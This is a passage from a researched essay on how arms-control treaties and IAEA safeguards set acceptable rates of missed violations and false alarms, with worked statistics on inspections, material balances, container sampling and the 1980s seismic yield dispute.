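Suppose a country secretly adds ten missiles a month, and the violation becomes significant at 200 extra missiles, after 20 months. If the other side needs six months to respond, its monitor has 14 months to detect the violation. A monitor with a 20% chance of noticing it in any given month, independently of the other months, would have a 96% chance of noticing it in time. With a 10% monthly chance, it would have a 77% chance. A weak monitor can therefore meet the standard when cheating is slow. But if the country could build all 200 missiles in five months, even instant detection would not leave the six months needed to respond.

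*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a monitor discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

A country with strong forces can tolerate more cheating because it is better able to respond. Robert Gates, the defence secretary in 2010, told the Senate that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way under New START. His letter appears in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty. Gates credited the inspections, but much of his confidence in the treaty's verification rested on American forces. He pointed out that American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that the US could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles.

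The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but according to the same report, the US could do little in response except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. Earlier detection would have given the US more time to respond, but it would not have improved the options.

Finally, the violator must lose the benefit of the violation. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles from the INF inspectors. But it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the US noticing, so the hidden force would decay. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Senator Jesse Helms challenged him by citing a military intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it had declared. If so, nearly a third of the missiles could have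 escaped the treaty. Nitze replied that the declared number was broadly within the range of US estimates, and that no system could guarantee that nothing was hidden. His definition could allow monitors to miss many missiles, provided that those missiles were of little use.

### Misses that negotiators chose to accept

The US accepted some gaps in monitoring for the sake of other goals. Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of finding every hidden missile. The US did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access to American sites.

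In the START talks, the US pressed for permanent monitors at factories that made solid-fuel rocket motors, which would have made it harder to build mobile missiles in secret. It dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief US negotiator acknowledged that this reduced confidence about hidden missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage "questionable", but still accepted the treaty as a whole.

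The inspections themselves were also far more likely to catch large violations than small ones. START and New START each allowed up to ten inspections a year in which inspectors counted the warheads on one missile. If inspectors choose missiles at random from the whole force, and some share of missiles carries illegal extra warheads, the chance of finding at least one is:

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in three years |
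|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

In practice, a country that cheated could keep its overloaded missiles away from inspectors by leaving them on patrol, although the U.S. Senate report argues that this would not work for long because crews and equipment must return to base too often. New START also let Russia put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so a single surplus warhead might be a clerical error. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010), who had run the State Department's verification bureau, objected that inspectors who found an unexpected count on one missile would learn nothing about the others.

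### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the US asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. They did not resolve these disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

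Daley argues that neither number came from seismology, and a rough calculation supports this. If one of 50 unexplained tremors in a year were a bomb test and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. Better clues about where to look would raise both figures, but it is hard to see a technical reason for calling seven inspections adequate and three inadequate.

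The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that what counts as adequate verification is settled politically, within technical limits. Scientists can establish what an instrument detects and how often it raises a false alarm, but not how much of the remaining risk a country should accept. Her example is decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method is real, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions in which it would work best, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to carry out and how bad it would be to get caught. They were still arguing in October 1999, when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that small tests could escape detection and still help a weapons programme, and supporters said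 that tests so small would not threaten the US.

The 1992 debate on START fits Gallagher's account. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that its confidence in US monitoring depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that the same gaps in monitoring would otherwise have worried it far more. The sensors had not improved. The committee's judgement was political but reasonable, since cheating had become both less likely and less dangerous.

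Other political standards are impossible to meet. The analyst Amrom Katz liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI replied that this is true by definition and that no evidence could disprove it. Some politicians went further in the late 1950s, when they accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get far ahead in long-range missiles. US intelligence had found no large deployment, but some, including John F. Kennedy, took the lack of evidence as a sign that one was imminent.

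### Do small violations add up?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, criticised this tolerance in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). The paper warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance. If 200 hidden missiles would matter, then so would ten separate violations of 20 missiles each, but a monitor that judged each violation alone would dismiss all ten.

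Small violations are also evidence of a government's intentions. A government that breaks minor rules for little gain may well break major ones for a larger gain, and it may be testing how the other side reacts. If the other side ignores minor breaches, its objections to a serious one will be less credible.

In *The Verification Issue*, Dewey (1987) argued that Moscow had already learned that it could benefit from cheating. It had built a new type of mobile missile in violation of SALT II and a giant radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty. US intelligence took about 18 months to notice the radar because it was not looking for one there. Dewey thought that both projects had real military value, yet Moscow faced almost no penalty. Western trade and loans continued while Americans argued about what to do. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*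 repeated an old warning that democratic governments may find it politically difficult to react even when they detect an evasion. A standard that lets them call violations insignificant makes inaction easier, and leaders who have staked their reputations on a treaty have a strong incentive to do so.

Much of this criticism concerns what governments did after they detected a violation, so better detection would not have helped. The US knew about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years before the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke the treaty. In *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) similarly expected enforcement to be harder and more important than verification in a world without nuclear weapons.

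Pursuing every small breach also requires closer monitoring and produces more false alarms. The INF Treaty gives an idea of what such monitoring finds. Hafemeister reviews six violations from the official US list and concludes that none mattered militarily and that most came from sloppiness or disagreements over procedure. Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when they should have moved them separately, parked some missiles just outside the boundaries of two destruction sites, and moved training launchers without giving notice. The Soviet Union changed its transport practices and agreed to give notice after the US objected, and the two sides redrew the boundaries of the destruction sites. START was similar. In 15 years its joint commission issued 55 agreements and 40 joint statements, and according to the US Senate report, the likely motive for most breaches was to avoid the expense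 of complying.

The violations should also be weighed against what the treaties achieved. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty. The most serious breach that Hafemeister discusses involved 72 missiles, about 4% as many as it destroyed, which it had passed to three allies without declaring them. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* cites a US general who testified in 1985, during the Reagan administration's campaign against Soviet cheating, that Moscow had complied with the large majority of its treaties.

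This reply does not answer the critics' point about accumulation, which Baker's 1992 addition in effect conceded. A monitor can record marginal violations and raise them with the other side without treating each one as a reason to leave the treaty. But it has to detect them first, so Baker's addition requires better detection than Nitze's definition does alone.

### When arsenals are small

Ten hidden warheads would add 0.2% to an arsenal of 5,000 but 20% to an arsenal of 50. If every other country had disarmed completely, the country hiding them would have the world's only nuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, concluded in 1961 that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink.

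Opponents of New START used the same argument. The treaty reduced both warheads and inspections, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) argued that verification needed to become more reliable as warhead numbers fell. The Foreign Relations Committee accepted that a Russian breakout might matter more at lower numbers, but military leaders had assured it that a breakout from the treaty's limits was unlikely to be significant.

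SIPRI doubted Wiesner's rule because the rule assumes that distrust stays constant. Arsenals grew after 1961, so by Wiesner's logic verification demands should have eased, but they became stricter. SIPRI suggested that suspicion rises and falls with the number of weapons, so countries that had mostly disarmed would trust each other more. That fits the 1990s well. But countries can lose trust faster than they can rebuild an inspection system. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, when the Russian and American arsenals were far smaller than in the Cold War but relations were the worst they had been in decades.

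A complete ban makes each missed violation more dangerous but also makes violations easier to prove. Dewey pointed out that if a treaty allows 33 missiles, an observer who sees one must work out whether it is one of the permitted 33. If the treaty allows none, a single sighting is enough to prove a violation.

### Treaties and payments compared

The two kinds of monitoring differ in almost every property that makes a steady rate of error tolerable:

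| Property | Card payments and email | Nuclear arms treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Billions a year | Dozens of sites, and at most 18 inspections a year under New START |
| Worst loss from one miss | Usually small; the average British card fraud is £158 | A change in the military balance |
| Reversibility | Banks refund money, and recipients can recover messages | States can destroy hidden weapons but cannot unlearn the results of a test |
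| Feedback | Customers report most card fraud quickly | A successful violation may stay hidden for years |
| Who judges | The bank or provider, with regulators and courts above it | Each government for itself |
| Who pays for a miss | Law and contracts divide the loss | The country that obeyed the rules |

The gap in the number of cases between arms control and fraud or spam detection is smaller than it appears. Inspections are rare, but in New START's first 11 months the United States and Russia also exchanged more than 1,700 notifications about their forces. Analysts could check these against each other and against satellite images. There are still too few violations to estimate a miss rate, but analysts have enough data to learn what normal activity looks like.

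The size of the worst loss depends on preparation. Gates argued, when discussing submarines, that the US had already limited the harm that any Russian cheating could do, much as a card network limits its losses by capping what a thief can spend. Commercial losses can also be large, as in some scams.

Some treaty violations have been easier to reverse than commercial errors. The Soviet Union dismantled its Krasnoyarsk radar, whereas a customer whose bank closes an account over a suspicion it doesn't disclose may never get the account back. A violation is harder to reverse if the violator keeps some gain after correcting it. A country that has run a secret nuclear test keeps what it learned, while a dismantled radar leaves little behind.

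Banks struggle to learn about their false declines, and treaty monitors may not discover a miss until someone else reveals it. The US learned of the 72 undeclared Soviet missiles only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its share. But inspections can show a government that it has been too suspicious. According to the US Senate report, visits to Russian bases showed that some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high.

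Arms control does differ from fraud and spam detection in who judges. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision about compliance as essentially political, and the two governments have no higher court to appeal to. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) says the US was the only country that formally assessed whether others were complying with their arms control commitments. Banks and email providers also judge in their own interest, but a customer can take a bank to court, as the Polish fraud victim did. A sender whose mail is marked as spam has little more recourse than a country the US has accused of a violation.

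In commerce, the party that makes a mistake does not always bear the loss. European customers, for example, have been left with card fraud losses. Under a treaty, the country that missed the violation bears the military risk and pays for the response, so it has a strong reason to monitor well. It can also respond in a way that leaves the violator worse off. The Senate committee noted that Russian negotiators were very sensitive to America's ability to load extra warheads onto its missiles. If Russia had cheated and America had responded this way, Russia would have faced a larger arsenal than before.

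## What error rates did nuclear inspectors set for themselves?

US officials declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to answer the equivalent question so that it could tell its inspectors how often to visit a plant and how many containers to check. It set numerical targets for the size of violation it wanted to catch, the deadline for catching it, and the rates of missed violations and false alarms.

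Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so inspectors can check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. The model agreement's objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define "timely" or "significant".

### Four numbers

The IAEA gave the problem to a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group spent several years on it and proposed four numbers in 1977. The significant quantity is the amount of material at which one can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The detection time is the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The other two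 are the detection probability and the false alarm probability.

In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) explained the values it was using. Most of those in the IAEA's 2022 glossary are the same:

| | 1983 booklet | 2022 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity of plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Significant quantity of highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
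| Significant quantity of low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Time to make bomb parts from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 7–10 days |
| The same, from plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 1–3 months |
| The same, from low-enriched uranium | About a year | 3–12 months |
| Detection probability | 90–95% | 20%, 50% or 90%, as planning levels for samples |
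| False alarm probability | Under 5% | Small, for example 1% |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The significant quantities are larger than the amount inside a bomb because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

The IAEA based its detection times on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. It aimed to keep the two times within the same order of magnitude, which it took to mean that detection could take up to three times as long. By the time Cochran wrote, the timeliness goals were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if the material was still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

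The IAEA admitted in 1983 that these numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and were partly a matter of policy. This is most obvious for the two probabilities. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs and how long it takes to shape the metal, but they can't use physics to show that a 95% chance of detection is adequate and an 85% chance is not.

The IAEA used the 5% limit on false alarms only to decide how many items to check. It expected the real rate to be far lower because inspectors would follow up any anomaly before drawing a conclusion. The 5% therefore applies to alerts, and the agency published no equivalent figure for findings. In 1982 it inspected about 500 facilities, so one test at each with a 5% false alarm probability would have produced about 25 false alerts even if every country was honest.

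Inspectors found numerous anomalies every year. The IAEA attributed most of them to printing errors, faulty instruments, measurement errors and differences of interpretation, and by 1983 it had resolved them all without concluding that any country had diverted material. The record would look the same if inspectors had wrongly dismissed a real diversion, so it is better evidence about false findings than about missed diversions.

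### Balancing the books

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. An assembly contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium, so a correct count reveals a loss well below the goal. Counting does not work at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, so its operator has to measure what enters and leaves.

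The operator then draws up a material balance, much as a shop checks its stock against its receipts:

material balance = opening stock + material in − material out − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the balance would be zero. Actual measurements have errors, and Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain how statisticians allow for them in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. A balance combines many measurements, so its total error roughly follows a bell curve. The standard deviation, sigma, measures the curve's width. When nothing has been taken, about two-thirds of balances lie within one sigma of zero.

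To hold false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.65 sigma, which only 5% of honest balances exceed. A theft moves the whole curve upward by the amount stolen. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be another 1.65 sigma higher. The smallest loss that the test detects with 95% probability is therefore

1.65 sigma + 1.65 sigma = 3.3 sigma.

Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of spent fuel, and sigma is 1% of that, or 80 kg. The threshold is then about 132 kg. The test reliably detects only a loss of about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses often escape:

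| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance that the balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Stealing enough plutonium for a bomb raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%, so the annual balance is almost useless against a theft of that size. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) similarly puts the smallest reliably detectable loss at 246 kg for an 800-tonne plant with 1% uncertainty.

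Lowering the false alarm probability makes the test somewhat less sensitive. At 1%, the figure the IAEA mentions in its 2022 glossary, the threshold rises to 2.33 sigma and the reliably detectable loss to 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities. No threshold would make the test reliable for a loss of 8 kg, because the measurements are too uncertain. To detect that loss with the original error rates, the plant would need a sigma of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of its annual plutonium. The IAEA put measurement uncertainty at about 1% in 1983, and Kuperman and colleagues found that the IAEA's expected figure for reprocessing plants was still 1% in 2001.

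Some of the missing material may still be in the building, as powder stuck to the inside of pipes and equipment. The operator may have to dismantle them to recover it. Kuperman and colleagues point out that if inspectors report a possible diversion at once, they may well be wrong, but if they wait for the powder to be recovered, they may miss the deadline for timely detection.

The IAEA responded to these limits partly by relaxing its goals. In 1983 it said that setting a target nobody could meet with existing technology would be unreasonable. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it said, it aimed to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one. It had a fair argument for the higher threshold at these plants, because a country would still have to enrich the stolen uranium or put it through a reactor, and inspectors might detect that step.

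That argument does not work for separated plutonium, which a country can turn into bomb parts within weeks. For large plants, the agency adopted an "accountancy verification goal" equal to the loss it could expect its measurements to detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered its standard to fit the safeguards instead of improving them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had the same worry about START.

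Besides checking the plant's accounts, inspectors seal tanks, install cameras and, at some plants, stay on site. The 6% leaves out these measures, which may make a theft much riskier, but the IAEA said in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate by how much, and Burr and colleagues still called this difficult in 2019. The target of 90–95% applied to accounting alone, so nobody could say whether a plant that missed it would have met it with the other measures counted.

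### Testing more often

Another way to reduce sigma is to balance the books more often, since less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. But each balance adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm probability, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly probability at 5%, the inspectors must cut the probability for each test to 0.43% by raising the threshold to 2.63 sigma. Burr and colleagues set the false alarm rate per year in this way.

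Even with the higher thresholds, frequent balances are much better at catching a sudden theft. These figures are for the same plant, assuming that sigma stays at 1% of the plutonium handled in each period:

| Balances per year | Sigma | Alarm threshold | Sudden loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| 12 | 6.7 kg | 17.5 kg | 28.5 kg |
| 52 | 1.5 kg | 4.8 kg | 7.3 kg |

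The weekly figure is just below one significant quantity, and the physicist Marvin Miller reached a similar conclusion about weekly inventories in 1990. But the figure is optimistic, because the error in measuring the stock inside the plant does not shrink when the period gets shorter.

A weekly inventory is also impractical, because the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure the contents, which takes about a week at a large plant. In 1983 the IAEA thought that a plant could manage at most four such shutdowns a year, and that most operators would resist more than one or two. It was studying "near-real-time" accounting as an alternative, in which instruments estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant runs. Those estimates are less accurate than a full inventory.

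Frequent tests are worse at catching slow theft. Suppose the errors in twelve monthly balances are independent, and a thief takes an amount that a single annual test would detect with 95% probability. If the thief spreads the theft evenly over the year, the chance that at least one monthly test raises an alarm is only about 43%. Each month's loss looks like measurement error, and the higher threshold makes an alarm less likely.

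Critics of the SALT treaties made the same complaint about a monitor that judges each small violation alone. Accountants have a partial remedy called Page's test, which keeps a running total. After each balance, they update the total P:

new P = the larger of 0 and (old P + balance / sigma − k)

An alarm sounds when P exceeds a set limit. The allowance k stops ordinary errors from building up, but a steady loss still raises P every month. A small k is better for detecting slow thefts and a large k for sudden ones, so Burr and colleagues suggest running two versions together. But if inspectors judge each year separately, taking half a significant quantity in each of two years is harder to detect than taking it all in one, though the bomb then takes longer to make.

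### Checking the containers

So far the thief has not falsified the plant's records and has relied on measurement error to hide the loss. A cheating operator could instead falsify the records so that the books balance. Some containers would then hold less than the amount on their labels, and inspectors would have to measure them to find out.

They rarely have time to measure them all, so they choose a random sample. If they check n of N containers, the chance of missing any particular one is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all of D emptied containers is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable probability of a miss, gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

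n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

D is the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that the thief must empty four. Inspectors would need to check:

| Detection probability | Containers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 50% | 32 |
| 90% | 88 |
| 95% | 106 |

The formula assumes that an inspector who measures a tampered container will notice the tampering. That is reasonable if the container is empty. But the thief could take 40 grams from each of the 200 containers and still get 8 kg. Every container in the sample would be 2% short, and an inspector with a portable instrument might not detect the shortfall in any of them. Burr and colleagues cite errors of 2% to 4% for measurements of uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide.

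The IAEA therefore divides its samples between quick measurements that reveal an empty container and slower ones that reveal a small shortfall. It also averages the differences between the operator's figures and its own. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors that all the measurements share, such as those caused by a badly calibrated instrument.

The IAEA warns in its glossary that the achieved detection probability may therefore be lower than the level in the table. A team from the agency and several US laboratories built a simulation to estimate the difference for thefts of up to two significant quantities (*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, 2021). They tested the usual assumption that a thief takes the same amount from every container, and found that partial thefts were considerably more complicated than the standard model implies.

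Inspectors also have to estimate sigma from limited data. Burr and colleagues consider a case where inspectors have ten pairs of measurements from each of three past inspections, and errors vary as much between inspections as within them. If the inspectors set the threshold at the textbook 1.65 sigma, the true false alarm probability is 5% or less only 38% of the time. To be 99% sure of staying within 5%, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.94 sigma and accept more misses.

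Better instruments improve detection more than a different alarm threshold does. In *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (1981), Mullen and Reardon varied seven features of a model inspection system for plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. The inspectors' measurement accuracy, the amount they were trying to detect and the plant's throughput had the largest effects on detection probability. The chosen false alarm probability was not among the most important factors for detection or cost.

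### Are the quantities too large and the deadlines too long?

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the IAEA's goals were too lax even if inspectors met them. He had argued in earlier work that the significant quantities should be about eight times smaller, at 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

His group's estimates of what a bomb requires depend heavily on the skill of its makers and the size of the explosion:

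| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | Highly enriched uranium, low skill | Highly enriched uranium, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

An eightfold cut is appropriate for a skilled country that would settle for a small bomb. For an unskilled country that wants a 20-kiloton bomb, the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is close to Cochran's 6 kg, especially once manufacturing losses are counted. The agency acknowledged in 1983 that advanced techniques could reduce the amount needed, but treated these techniques as special cases available to countries that already had nuclear weapons.

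A smaller significant quantity would also take more work to verify. In the store with 200 containers, a thief who needed 1 kg would need to open only one, so inspectors would have to check 180 containers instead of 88 for a 90% detection probability. At the reprocessing plant, the smallest loss that the balance could reliably detect would still be 263 kg, but it would count as 263 significant quantities instead of 33.

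Cochran's criticism of the deadlines is stronger. He accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into bomb parts, because by his reconstruction Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. He was puzzled that the IAEA gave itself a month to notice missing metal, which is about three weeks longer than a country might need to finish the parts.

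Meeting a deadline of 7 to 10 days would not solve the problem, because diplomacy takes longer. Cochran doubted that the agency's staff could even write their report, and its board send it to the UN Security Council, in the time available. If a country can make bomb parts in ten days and the response takes two months, verification cannot be effective, however good the inspectors are. I think this is a better argument against letting countries hold separated plutonium than for inspecting it more often.

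Spent fuel gives inspectors more time if the country has no plant to process it. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a country could build a crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and have 10 kg of plutonium a week later. A country that already has a declared plant can skip the construction, so Cochran thought the shorter conversion time for separated plutonium should apply to it.

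The IAEA's main defence is that its goals are guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. Taking a full inventory every seven to ten days would stop a plant from producing anything. The agency also thought a sudden theft unlikely, because the country would know that the next inventory would expose it and could instead leave the treaty legally with three months' notice. A slow theft takes months to yield enough material for a bomb, so a short deadline for detection matters less.

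The agency gave a similar answer to the worry that a country might take a little from each of many plants, keeping each loss below the detectable amount. It argued that such a plan would risk exposure because it would involve many operators and their staff, and that the inspections needed to rule it out would be politically unacceptable. These are reasonable arguments about what countries will tolerate, but they do not raise the detection probabilities. Calling a number a guideline also makes it easier to miss without consequences.

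### Sites that nobody has declared

All of these calculations start from material that a country has declared, so inspectors cannot work out a measurement uncertainty for a building they do not know about. After inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to plan its work around each country as a whole, including places where it had no cameras and no accounting records to check.

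Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, tried to supply a number anyway, because the IAEA must somehow divide its budget between declared sites and the search for secret ones. They considered four methods:

- **Analogy.** Assume that a full search for secret sites misses 10% of them, as a full set of inspections does at declared sites. Half the effort would then give half the detection probability, or 45%. This is simple, but the authors concede that the figures are nearly impossible to validate.
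- **Bayesian inference.** Start with a prior probability that the country is cheating and update it with each piece of evidence. Nobody knows the prior, and treating countries equally would mean using the same one for all of them, however different they are.
- **Past cases.** Divide the number of missed violations by the number of all violations. There have been few cases, and a violation that remains hidden never enters the count.
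- **Process errors.** Estimate how often analysts fail at each of five steps, from planning a search to passing on the results, and combine the failures. If each step independently fails 10% of the time, the whole process misses 41% of violations. To get down to 10%, each step could fail only about 2% of the time.

The last method at least shows where the process could improve, but someone still has to guess the error at each step. None of the four methods gives a detection probability as trustworthy as one from a material balance.

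A country usually needs several steps to make a bomb, which gives inspectors more than one chance to detect it. It might divert spent fuel, extract the plutonium at one site and turn it into metal at another. Listner and colleagues multiply the probabilities of missing each step to get the probability of missing them all. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each of three steps, they have an 87.5% chance of detecting at least one. With a 20% chance at each step, they still have a 49% chance overall. This may be why planners can accept low detection probabilities for individual activities. As with any combination of monitors, the gain depends on the misses being independent, and a government that hides one site well will probably hide the others well too.

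The IAEA has taken a more modest approach in practice. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno 2022, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) describes targets for how often analysts should study a country's nuclear capabilities and how often inspectors should make certain visits. Managers can check whether staff met those targets, but the targets measure effort, so analysts could complete every study on schedule and still miss a secret plant. In *How Much is Enough?*, European Commission researchers apply search theory to the same problem and say it is unresolved how to balance searching for secret sites with watching declared ones.

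When the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may reduce inspections at some of the country's declared sites, on the theory that stolen material would be of little use without a secret plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues object that this reasoning requires high confidence in the agency's ability to find every such plant and assumes that the country cannot send the material abroad. The agency can calculate the detection probability of the inspections it reduces, but it has no way to calculate how often the conclusion behind the reduction is wrong.

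### How far inspectors meet the goals

Outsiders have trouble finding out how often the IAEA meets its goals. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, reports that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more or longer inspections. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that detection probabilities at plants handling bulk material were below the recommended 90–95%.

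The workload has grown much faster than the number of inspections. The agency carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities in 1982 and 1,750 in 2010, and by 2012 it had 1,125 facilities under safeguards. Inspections per facility therefore fell from about 3.4 to about 1.6. Roberts adds that the number of significant quantities under safeguards rose fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant. Cameras and remote monitoring may have made up some of the difference, so detection did not necessarily fall by half.

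Even meeting the goals would not have been enough. Roberts examined the four best-known recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA appeared to have met its timeliness goals in all of them while the activity continued, but it detected the violation only in North Korea. An agency can meet a 95% goal at every declared plant and still miss a programme elsewhere.

The IAEA's director general must tell its board when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", for instance because a country has turned inspectors away or restricted their equipment. Such a report neither clears the country nor accuses it, but the board may then impose the same penalties as for a violation. This had happened twice by 1983, and both cases were later resolved. Without this rule, a country could avoid detection by keeping inspectors out.

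Events in Iran have since tested how much such a rule can achieve. The IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium had been one month. In October 2025, about four months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* (Sokolski, 2025) included among the open questions where all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium were, some of it highly enriched, and whether inspectors would regain full access to Iran's declared sites.

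## What have false accusations and missed violations cost, and how do treaties guard against both?

The IAEA resolved its early anomalies without accusing any country of diverting nuclear material, but national governments have been quicker to make accusations. The United States has several times announced or leaked a suspected violation before its own experts agreed on the evidence, and it has learned of some real violations very late. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, partly because few other countries publish formal compliance assessments.

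### The 150-kiloton dispute

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for years, but both promised to respect the limit. The US estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, using a formula based on explosions in Nevada. For large tests the formula was

log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

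The rock deep below the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on cold, solid rock, so the same bomb makes a bigger signal there. American analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the formula. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, report that the government settled on 0.2 in 1977, despite evidence that the correction should be at least 0.40. Two separate methods later put it at about 0.45. The difference looks small, but the scale is logarithmic. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, among the largest after 1976, the formula gives:

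| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

The test looks like a flagrant violation with the official correction, but the better correction puts its estimated yield close enough to 150 kilotons for measurement error to explain the excess.

The Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* agreed, and complained that the Carter administration had introduced the correction rather than confront Moscow. It also noted that most of the suspicious tests came from one area in Kazakhstan, but an error in the correction for that area would produce the same pattern.

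Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to look into the dispute. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. Roughly as many American tests exceeded the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Countries that complied would produce estimates like these, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be measured as slightly too high.

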